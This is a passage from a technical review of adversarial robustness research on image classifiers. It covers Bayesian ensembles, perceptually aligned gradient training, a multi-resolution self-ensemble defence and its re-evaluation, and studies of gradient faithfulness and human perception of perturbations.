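The attacks in both papers followed the average of the members' loss gradients. For an ensemble, this differs from the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. Let $p_i$ be the probability that network $i$ gives the correct class, and let $L_i = -\log p_i$ be its loss. The average of the loss gradients gives every network the same weight:

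$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla_x L_i$$

The ensemble's own prediction is $\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$. Differentiating its loss, $-\log \bar p$, gives

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x L_i$$

The gradient of the ensemble's loss is a weighted average of the members' loss gradients, with more weight on the networks that assign a higher probability to the correct class. It differs from the plain mean of those gradients because the loss takes the logarithm of the probability. The mean of the members' *probability* gradients does equal the gradient of the ensemble's probability.

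Suppose ten networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. If an attack lowers one network's probability to 0.000001 and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss rises from 0.01 to about 1.39. The ensemble's probability for the correct class falls only to 0.89, so its answer stays the same. An attack that raises the average loss can therefore waste effort on networks that are already wrong.

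The two gradients are identical wherever every network gives the correct class the same probability. This holds on the data manifold in the limit of the theorem, so the distinction does not affect the theorem. It does matter in experiments, where the networks disagree more as an attack moves the input away from the data.

### Attacking Bayesian networks again

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, accept the analysis of the infinite limit but reject the experimental evidence for robustness. They examined the published code for the 2020 and 2022 papers and found three problems:

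- The attacks used the average of the loss gradients, which for the usual losses is a weaker attack than using the loss of the averaged prediction.
- The networks' class scores were so large that the calculation overflowed and returned a gradient of zero for many samples.
- The code applied the step that turns class scores into probabilities twice. This made the probabilities more even and weakened the attacks.

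With these problems fixed, the HMC network's MNIST accuracy under PGD was 2.19%, compared with the 97.0% first reported, and the variational network's was 0.07%, compared with 93.8%. These comparisons overstate the effect of the errors, because Feng and colleagues used a bound of 0.3 and the original experiments used 0.1.

They also trained their own networks with HMC, standard variational inference and two other inference methods. Function-space variational inference works with the distribution of a network's outputs rather than its weights, and Monte Carlo dropout makes an ensemble from one network by switching off random neurons. The table below gives the networks' robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. They were small convolutional networks on the first two collections and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, and all were more than 92% accurate on unaltered images.

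| Method | MNIST, bound 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, bound 0.1 | CIFAR-10, bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57% | 6.73% | not tested |
| Variational inference | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Single ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

None of the Bayesian methods did meaningfully better than a single ordinary network. Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6% for HMC at the bound used in the Fashion-MNIST column, although their networks had a different design. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller bounds and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. Their HMC networks had only about 100,000 parameters because larger ones took too much computation, so their results don't show how robust a large HMC network would be.

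These results are compatible with the theorem. Real networks have limited width, limited data and some remaining loss, so their gradients need not cancel, and the attack could follow any gradient that remained. Feng and colleagues needed only ten posterior samples at each step.

The number of samples matters because an attacker estimates the gradient from one set of random draws, and the model classifies the altered image using another set. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, derived a condition under which a prediction withstands such an attack. The condition explains why models seem more robust when their gradients vary more and average to a shorter vector, and why attacks get stronger with more samples. When gradients partly cancel, their average gets shorter, so a weak attack can fail even though adversarial examples still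 exist.

No one seems to have published a reply to Feng and colleagues defending the original figures. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) develops further attacks, including some on a Bayesian neural network. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, cite Feng and colleagues in concluding that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness. They propose building in robustness by adding a model of the attacker to the Bayesian calculation. Standard adversarial training is a limiting case of their method.

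### What complete cancellation would look like

If the ensemble members' loss gradients cancelled completely, a picture of their average would be blank. But according to Srinivas and colleagues, robust training removes the off-manifold part of the gradient and leaves a recognisable part.

The gradient of the prediction need not be zero in the same limit. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a prediction can vary along the manifold even when the loss is zero everywhere on it. They argue that averaging over the posterior removes only the off-manifold part of the prediction's gradient, and that what remains matches the gradient of the true function. In principle, people might be able to recognise features in what remains. But it would be small if the classes are easy to tell apart, because the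 true probability of "dog" stays near 1 across plausible pictures of dogs. They tested whether averaged explanations stay stable under attack, but not whether people can recognise anything in them.

Menn and colleagues' averages over 270 classifiers were not blank, so the perturbations must have shared a component that did not cancel. This does not contradict the theorem, because those classifiers were not drawn from a posterior and had not reached zero loss. The recognisable shapes suggest that at least some of the shared component lies along the data manifold. Some of it could also lie off the manifold, if ordinary training pushes every network the same way, as it does in Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

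The pictures don't show how much of the gradient cancelled, because researchers rescale them for display. An average that has lost 99% of its length can look as strong as one that has lost none. A better test would measure how much of the averaged gradient lies along the manifold and how much lies off it. In the regression problem of Bortolussi and colleagues, the widest ensemble's slope off the line was as little as 1% of its slope along the line. The proportion is still unknown for ensembles of image classifiers.

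## Whether readable gradients make a model robust

Robust training tends to make a network's gradients readable. Testing the reverse, whether readable gradients make a network robust, is harder because it requires networks whose gradients became readable without robust training. Training on attacked images would make a network robust whatever its gradients looked like.

### Training gradients to point in a chosen direction

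Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on unaltered images only, and added a term to the loss that depends on the direction of the gradients:

$$L(x,y) = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1-\frac{\nabla_x f_c(x)^\top g(x,c)}{\|\nabla_x f_c(x)\|\,\|g(x,c)\|}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f_c(x)$ is the raw score for class $c$, $g(x,c)$ is the target for that score's gradient, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between gradient and target, so the term is zero when every gradient points in the same direction as its target. The gradients' length doesn't affect the term, whereas the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez depends only on length.

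Since nobody knows the ideal gradient for a photograph, Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the image $x$ towards some representative $r_c$ of the class, so $g(x,c)=r_c-x$. The representative was one arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the training image of that class most similar to $x$. The fourth target comes from a diffusion model and uses Bayes' rule:

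$$g(x,c) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy copy of $x$. The amount of noise has to be moderate. With too much, the target has little to do with the picture, and with too little, the two terms on the left are almost identical.

The two-pixel classifier shows how such a loss could make a model robust. The score for class A is $x_1+3x_2$, and the score for class B can be its negative. At the picture $(1,0)$, with $(-1,0)$ as the representative of class B, the target for B's gradient is $(-2,0)$. The actual gradient is $(-1,-3)$, and its cosine with the target is 0.32. The cosine reaches 1 only when the weight on the unused pixel is zero. Setting that weight to zero increases the picture's distance from the decision boundary from 0.32 to 1. The target lies along the data, so matching it removes the part of the gradient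 that points away from the data.

Ganz and colleagues ran a similar experiment with points along a line in a plane, training one small network with nearest-neighbour targets and another in the ordinary way. Both classified unaltered points perfectly. Under PGD, the network trained with nearest-neighbour targets kept 75.5% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell to 0%.

They then trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and attacked both with AutoAttack. The L2 bound is 0.5 and the L-infinity bound is 8/255. "Unaltered" below means accuracy on unaltered images.

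| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, L2 | ResNet-18, L-infinity | Transformer, unaltered | Transformer, L2 | Transformer, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Target: one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Target: class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
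| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

Even the crude targets made the ResNet considerably robust to L2 attacks. The diffusion targets worked best, and they were the only ones that helped the transformer much. The models were consistently less robust to L-infinity attacks, which Ganz and colleagues attribute to the cosine being a Euclidean measure, like the L2 norm.

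The pattern held on other image collections. STL has ten classes and only 5,000 training photographs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of pictures 64 pixels square. These are ResNet-18's accuracies under AutoAttack with an L2 bound:

| Data set | Ordinary | Class-mean target | Diffusion target | Adversarial, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 0.00% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 46.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.00% | 19.94% | 29.25% | 30.51% |
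| Tiny ImageNet | 2.37% | 19.21% | 25.21% | not tested |

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, which helps explain its poor result on STL. Four networks of older or less common designs also reached between 35.8% and 42.0% L2 robustness on CIFAR-10 when trained with diffusion targets. Raising $\lambda$ made the networks more robust and made large attacks look, by eye, more like the target class.

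The same loss can supplement adversarial training. Adding it to L2 adversarial training of a ResNet-18 raised robust accuracy from 60.82% to 61.73% under L2 attacks and from 19.63% to 23.52% under L-infinity attacks, which the network had not been trained against. Ganz and colleagues also added it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version. Robust accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% under L-infinity attacks and from 57.41% to 62.66% under L2 attacks.

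### What the added robustness shows

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain gains this large. The networks have standard designs and involve no randomness, and one of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients. The ResNet trained with diffusion targets also beat the L2 adversarially trained one on five of seven other attacks, including blurring and reduced contrast. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the L2 bound to 1.0, the ResNet trained with diffusion targets kept 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the adversarially trained one.

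The comparisons with adversarial training are less impressive, because the baselines were weak. The L-infinity adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 37.59% accuracy under attack, while RobustBench lists 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method on a larger network. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) reports 53.08% under AutoAttack for TRADES on the same network design that Ganz and colleagues used, well above the 45.78% that Ganz and colleagues reached with their extra term. The term improved their own versions of these methods, but it might improve a well-tuned version less.

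The loss may also have a loophole, because it acts on raw class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function of the image to every score changes all the gradients without changing the predictions. Every target of the form $r_c-x$ contains the same $-x$, and a network could match that part with such a shift without becoming more robust. The diffusion targets have no common part, in the sense that they average to zero when weighted by the class probabilities. This may be one reason they worked better.

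A more basic question is whether readability caused the robustness. The diffusion target estimates how the probability of each class changes around an image. A network that learns this has learned something true about the classes, so one would expect it to resist attacks even if nobody could read its gradients. Testing whether readability itself matters would require training networks towards gradients that are readable but misleading, such as clear outlines of irrelevant objects, which Ganz and colleagues did not try. Their experiments show that training gradients to point towards the right class adds robustness, a narrower claim than the one in their title.

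### Copying gradients and explanations

Sarkar and colleagues trained a "student" network to match the gradients of an already robust "teacher", which had been adversarially trained. In the first phase, the student's gradient for the correct class had to resemble the teacher's. In the second, its loss gradient also had to match the teacher's most important pixels. They kept the top 90% of those pixels at first and reduced this to 50% in steps, so that an attacker would have to change the object itself.

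On CIFAR-10, the student classified 90.63% of unaltered images correctly and 54.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Sarkar and colleagues put its training time at 10–20% of adversarial training's, but the teacher must first be trained adversarially. When the teacher was trained adversarially on Tiny ImageNet and then fine-tuned normally on CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 59.59% to 46.60%. Ganz and colleagues point out that methods like this cannot be used to show that readable gradients cause robustness, because the teacher's robustness came from adversarial training.

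The same comparison by Sarkar and colleagues includes JARN, an earlier method that trains a network so that its loss gradient, after passing through a small additional network, resembles the input image. The version they list was 67.20% accurate under a single-step attack, 50.00% under five steps of PGD, 15.50% under twenty and 0.26% under AutoAttack. The additional network complicates the case, since the raw gradient need not look like the image. Still, the results show that training a gradient to contain the image does not guarantee robustness, and that testing with only five steps of PGD can greatly overstate it.

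In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined adversarial training with a loss that pulls each Grad-CAM heatmap towards a greyscale copy of the photograph. They used the greyscale copy in place of outlines drawn by people, which take more work to produce. On photographs from the LabelMe collection, their network was 55.66% accurate under a ten-step PGD attack with a bound of 0.02 (about 5/255), compared with 4.24% for ordinary training.

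Nearly all of this came from the adversarial term. Accuracy under attack on LabelMe stayed at 55.66% without the heatmap-matching term but fell to 11.32% without the adversarial term. Dropping the heatmap-matching term left robustness equal or better on six of eight datasets. The reduced version still penalised heatmaps that changed under attack, so it was not pure adversarial training. Matching heatmaps to the picture seems to have contributed little to robustness, although it often improved the explanations on Chen and colleagues' measures.

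### A readable gradient with a nearby adversarial example

*DeepDefense* (2025) aligns gradients with features at every layer of a network and gives a short argument for why this should help. If the loss gradient at $x$ is parallel to $x$, then $\delta^\top\nabla_x L = 0$ for any perturbation $\delta$ at right angles to $x$, so to a first approximation the perturbation leaves the loss unchanged.

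The argument is correct, but it covers only perturbations small enough for the first approximation to hold. The two-pixel pictures show what can go wrong beyond that. Replace the linear score with

$$f(x) = x_1 - 30x_2^2$$

All the pictures in the collection have $x_2=0$, so this classifier still labels every one correctly. Its gradient is $(1,-60x_2)$, which equals the ideal gradient $(1,0)$ on every picture in the collection, so it is perfectly aligned. Yet the decision boundary is only about 0.18 from the picture $(1,0)$, closer than the 0.32 of the linear classifier whose gradient pointed mostly at the unused pixel. An attacker who follows the gradient from $(1,0)$ misses the nearby adversarial examples, because the gradient leads along $x_1$, where the boundary is a distance of 1 away.

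A random start would expose the problem here, because the gradient points towards the boundary whenever $x_2$ is not zero. Attacks on real networks can fail for less obvious reasons.

The logit shift shows the same for any network, since it can make the gradients of the raw scores readable without removing any adversarial examples. Readable gradients therefore do not imply robustness. At most, the two might occur together in the networks people train in practice.

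### The interpretability-robustness hypothesis

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed such a link in 2024. Their hypothesis is that if attacks on a model typically produce changes that people can interpret, the model will also be robust. They built a classifier to support it, without adversarial training, in four steps:

1. Shrink a 32-pixel picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels square, enlarge each copy back to 32, and stack the copies with the original. The network then receives 12 colour channels instead of 3. Each copy gets its own random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour. The inspiration was the constant small movements of the human eye.
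2. Take a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it to classify these stacks, changing the weights slowly.
3. Attach a simple linear classifier to each intermediate layer, so that every layer makes its own prediction.
4. Combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

Step 3 relies on an observation about ordinary networks. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a network's final output to turn a dog into a car, most intermediate layers still indicated a dog. When they attacked an early, middle or late layer, each attack did most of its damage near the layer it targeted. Fooling many layers at once should therefore be harder than fooling one.

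Plain averaging would waste this advantage, because one badly fooled layer with an enormous score could outweigh the rest. If $Z_{n,c}$ is the score that predictor $n$ gives class $c$, CrossMax computes

$$\hat Z_{n,c}=Z_{n,c}-\max_{c'}Z_{n,c'},\qquad \tilde Z_{n,c}=\hat Z_{n,c}-\max_{n'}\hat Z_{n',c}$$

and takes the third-highest value of $\tilde Z_{n,c}$ over the layers as the final score for class $c$. (For separate networks of similar quality, it takes the median.) The first subtraction stops any one predictor from dominating, and the second does the same for any one class.

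Suppose an attack has fooled the third of three predictors, and they give "dog" and "car" the scores $(5,3)$, $(4,1)$ and $(0,20)$. The averages are 3 for "dog" and 8 for "car", so the attack succeeds. The first subtraction turns the scores into $(0,-2)$, $(0,-3)$ and $(-20,0)$, and the second changes nothing because the highest value for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "dog" and $-2$ for "car", so the answer is still "dog".

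Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported these accuracies under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at 8/255:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.44% | 25.00% |
| With the layers' predictions combined | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Three combined, with light adversarial training | 78.13% | 51.28% |

The best RobustBench entries used for comparison had 73.71% and 42.67%. If the results had held, a few epochs of fine-tuning would have matched or beaten years of work on adversarial training.

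There were reasons to doubt the figures even before anyone designed a special attack. Each comes from 128 to 512 test images. They also appear to give the accuracy when the attacked images go through the network once more, which gives a randomised model another chance to classify them correctly. For the three networks combined without adversarial training, the same table lists 68.75% and 37.32% after the second of AutoAttack's two attacks. The second figure, for CIFAR-100, is below the leaderboard's best rather than above it.

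The pictures supported the hypothesis well. Following the gradient turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it greener and spikier. Starting from a plain grey image, the same procedure produced recognisable objects for all 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

Some of this readability may come from the input format, not from anything robust that the network learned. Let $A_r$ be the operation that shrinks the picture to $r$ pixels square and enlarges it again, and let $G_r$ be the gradient with respect to that copy. Leaving out the random changes, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the original picture as

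$$\nabla_x L = \sum_r A_r^\top G_r$$

The 4×4-pixel copy contributes a coarse pattern with at most 16 independent values per colour, whatever the network's weights are. People notice coarse patterns much more easily than pixel-level static. Building the *attack* from several resolutions has a similar effect, even on standard classifiers.

### How the defence failed

Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and at first reported that almost no robustness was left. That result was wrong because each round of their attack treated the previous round's output as a new original, so the perturbations accumulated. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found that the perturbations, which were supposed to stay within 8/255, reached about 31/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255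 after twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and redid the work.

In the corrected version of February 2025, Zhang and colleagues kept every perturbation within the bound. They retrained models from the defence's public code and tested them on 100 images. Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, while the gradients stayed readable. With 100 images, the 11% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is far too small to explain the drop from 62%.

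They attribute the earlier figures to gradient masking, and several parts of the design could cause it. The random noise and shifts give the attacker a slightly different gradient at each pass, so a single gradient is a poor guide to the model's average behaviour. With CrossMax, each class's final score depends on at most two layers at a time, those with the highest and third-highest values. The gradient therefore contains no information about how to fool the other layers, and the layers that count can change after every step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this shifting target as an advantage of the rule. It makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them.

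They had looked for masking and thought it unlikely. In a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, replacing the third stage of CrossMax with a plain mean and omitting both subtractions lowered robust accuracy from 57.81% to 40.62%, not to zero. But that test kept both the adversarial training and the random, many-resolution input, so it can't rule out masking caused by the input.

Zhang and colleagues mention a similar earlier case, ME-Net, a 2019 defence that randomly deleted some of an image's pixels and reconstructed them before classifying the result. It too seemed robust until other researchers re-evaluated it in 2020 with attacks adapted to its design.

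Zhang and colleagues did not re-evaluate the larger models or the versions with adversarial training, so nobody has shown how far the 78.13% and 51.28% would fall. Fort ran his own attack, within the bound, on a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That is better than 14%, but less than half of the 48% first claimed. Both sides therefore measured robust accuracy well below the original claim.

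Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks should count as failures. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible classes. Most people called an attacked house a road and an attacked sea a mountain, as the model did. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new answer is arguably right. This is a fair objection to treating perturbations of 8/255 as harmless on tiny pictures. But two selected examples can't show how often perturbations do this, and they would have to do it very often to account for the difference between 14% and 48%.

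Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparison with a leading adversarially trained network also fits poorly with their hypothesis, because the more readable of the two models was less robust. Starting from a grey image, the adversarially trained network produced only suggestive patterns, while theirs produced clear objects. Yet the adversarially trained network had 42.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, two to three times what the re-evaluations found for versions of theirs.

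### Which claims survive

There is good evidence that robust training makes gradients more readable. This happens with adversarial training, gradient penalties and randomised smoothing, up to the point where robustness becomes excessive. In a related result, Salvatore and colleagues found in 2026 that the set of images a network classifies as examples of a concept has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. They hypothesise that adversarial examples exist because this set has far more dimensions for machines than for people.

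If they are right, that would explain why readable attacks are weak evidence of robustness. Following a gradient reveals one path into the set, and that path may lead to a convincing picture of a cat. The set can still contain a vast number of other images near a photograph of a dog that no person would call a cat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's hypothesis concerns what attacks *typically* look like, but robustness depends on whether any successful attack exists within the bound.

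Training a model to have perceptually aligned gradients can make it somewhat more robust. The best evidence is the results of Ganz and colleagues, which Smith and colleagues still cited in October 2026 as evidence that alignment and robustness each promote the other. As training targets, gradients that point towards the right class helped much more than heatmaps that resemble the photograph.

The readability of a model's gradients is a poor measure of its robustness. Aggarwal and colleagues' most weakly trained network had readable gradients but very little robustness at 8/255. Smith and colleagues' NegLS classifier scored higher for alignment than their undefended one but was less robust to perturbations of 0.0005.

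Readable gradients alone therefore do not guarantee that a model is robust. Researchers still have to test its robustness with attacks adapted to its design, or prove a bound on it, as Cohen and colleagues did for randomised smoothing.

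## Whether readable gradients show what the model uses and match human perception

A readable gradient does not guarantee robustness, but it might still be useful as an explanation. If a classifier's gradient outlines the dog in a photograph, a user may conclude that the classifier relied on the dog, or that it sees dogs much as people do. These conclusions need separate evidence. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model's answer depends on, whether or not it looks sensible. A model agrees with people to the extent that both treat the same pictures as alike. A classifier that recognised horses by the blue sky behind them could have a faithful gradient that covers the sky and still disagree with people about what a horse is.

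### Pictures with an uninformative half

Faithfulness is hard to check on photographs, because nobody knows which pixels a network relies on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoided this problem by making a set of pictures called BlockMNIST. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed with lines, which carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

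Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly, and blanking out the uninformative block almost never changed an answer. Both therefore relied on the digit. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients marked the uninformative block because a digit occupies that position in other pictures. They call this feature leakage. To test it, they made a version of the data in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on that version marked only the digit, as the hypothesis predicts.

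They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the data, where each picture has ten pixels. One of the first five is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, and the rest are 0. The position of the non-zero pixel varies from picture to picture. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they showed that some classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes has a gradient that is equally large at the first five positions, whichever one holds the signal, and zero at the last five. Theory predicts that gradient descent on such a network, if it converges, ends at a classifier with the widest margin. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, ordinary training produced this pattern, while adversarial training produced gradients that picked out the non-zero pixel.

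The ordinary gradient correctly measures how the score would respond to small changes, and faint digit-like strokes in the uninformative block would change the score. It misleads only a user who wants to know which part of this picture produced the answer. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a user could easily think it means the crossed square was important. Adversarial training removes the problem by changing the network so that it no longer responds to faint strokes in the wrong place. This fits the theory that robust training moves gradients towards the signal manifold, the part of the image that carries the label.

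Shah and colleagues also ruled out the simpler explanation that noisy gradients are left over from the network's random starting weights. On four image collections, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them. Much of the noise must therefore arise during training, so the two-pixel classifier, whose useless weight came entirely from its random start, is an incomplete model of real networks.

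### Testing gradients on natural images

For natural images, Shah and colleagues used a test that does not require knowing the right answer:

1. Rank the pixel values of every image by the size of the trained network's gradient.
2. Make one copy of the data set that keeps only the top-ranked values, say the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. Make another that keeps only the bottom 20%.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

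If large gradients mark informative pixels, the difference should be positive. A random ranking gives zero on average.

On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, ordinary ResNets had negative differences whenever the copies kept less than about 40% of the values, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Ordinary gradients did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing, but they passed the test on photographed house numbers. Adversarially trained networks had positive differences on all four collections, and the differences grew with the training bound. With three other network designs and 20% of the values kept, the differences were about $-5$, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

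Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient of a class score. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that anyone can alter this gradient without changing the network's predictions. Shah and colleagues got the same pattern when they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the loss gradient, which does not have this weakness.

The test is limited because it measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The positions of the blanked-out pixels could also help the new network, since a gradient that outlines a frog leaves a frog-shaped mask. Subtracting the accuracies should cancel some of this effect, because the bottom-ranked pixels leave a mask too. The BlockMNIST result is more convincing because the informative pixels are known in advance, but its pictures are far simpler than photographs. Both experiments indicate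 that adversarial training makes gradients more faithful as well as more readable.

### Why a clear picture can be unfaithful

Clearer pictures are not necessarily more faithful to what the model uses. A picture can be clear because it copies the photograph, as an edge detector does without using any model. Shah and colleagues note that several methods, including guided backpropagation, produce sharper pictures than the plain gradient but give much the same picture after researchers randomise the network's weights or the training labels. An explanation of what a network has learned should change under this randomisation, and the plain gradient does, although it is noisy.

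Conversely, an accurate picture of what a network uses can look like static. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns people cannot see, the picture should contain those patterns. Cleaning it up would then remove true information, and may not remove false information. When Shah and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and four other explanation methods on BlockMNIST, all five still marked the uninformative block for ordinary networks. For adversarially trained networks, all five marked only the digit.

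People are also poor at noticing when an explanation reveals a fault. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which participants failed to identify defective models from pictures of this kind and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

### Images that change what people see

Testing whether a model agrees with people requires human participants. Menn and colleagues asked people to label averaged perturbations, but those perturbations came from ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to alter photographs and tested whether the alterations changed what people saw.

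Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 participants online. In each trial, a picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant chose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "frog" or "insect". The researchers had altered the pictures by PGD, using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one of three trained adversarially with L2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. They limited the alterations to an L2 distance of 30. Random noise up to that size does not affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

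Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, while those from the network trained with a bound of 3 had a strong effect. At a distance of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular category, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, within the same distance, had no effect. The results also held for photographs from outside the data set (51% to 55%), and varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

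People can see these perturbations. An L2 distance of 30, spread evenly over a picture with 150,528 values, changes each value by about 20 levels out of 255. The altered pictures contain visible features of another animal, so participants who reported that animal were not clearly mistaken. Veerabadran and colleagues allowed much smaller changes and barely influenced people's choices.

The experiment shows that a robust network's gradients lead efficiently to changes that people find meaningful. The agreement is incomplete, because perturbations had to be about twice as large to affect people as often as they affected a second robust network. Training with a larger bound did not always help either. Perturbations from the network trained with a bound of 10 disrupted people's answers less than perturbations of the same size from the network trained with a bound of 3.

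### Inputs that a model cannot tell apart

Gaziv and colleagues started from a picture and looked for changes to it that affect both the model and people. The opposite approach is to look for changes that don't affect the model and check whether they affect people.

In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the idea to networks. They recorded a network's activations $A$ at some stage for a natural image, started from random noise, and changed the noise by gradient descent to minimise

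$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where $A'$ is the activations for the altered noise. After 24,000 steps, they kept the result only if the activations matched far better than those of random pairs of images and the network gave both images the same label. Engstrom and colleagues had used nearly the same procedure on the last hidden layer but judged the results by eye.

Feather and colleagues ran 12 online image experiments with a total of 270 participants, about 20 in most experiments. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. If a network ignores only what people ignore, participants should recognise its metamers as easily as the original photographs. They recognised ordinary networks' metamers from early stages but did little better than chance on those from the last stages, which mostly looked like noise. Much larger training sets, training without labels,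 and training that discourages reliance on texture did not solve the problem.

Adversarial training made metamers much easier for people to recognise than ordinary training did. Feather and colleagues measured this effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside, and found values above 0.85 in both network designs tested. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. Late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. People's scores probably overstate how recognisable these metamers are, because people can pick the right answer from 16 options even when a picture is badly distorted.

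More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One blurred its internal signals before shrinking them, and the other had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but the blurring version had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at intermediate stages. Adversarial training seems to help in some way besides making networks robust.

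The metamers that people failed to recognise tended to be unrecognisable to other networks too, so each ordinary network is insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks detect. Adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. This is a reason to expect averaging over networks to help, because an image that produces the intended response in many networks at once cannot depend on the peculiarities of one.

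### How regularisers make reconstructions look more human

Many published pictures of what a network has learned look better than these metamers because the researchers added a regulariser, an extra term that favours smooth or natural-looking images. When Feather and colleagues used a regulariser to generate metamers from an ordinary AlexNet, people recognised them more often, but still less often than metamers generated without one from an adversarially trained network.

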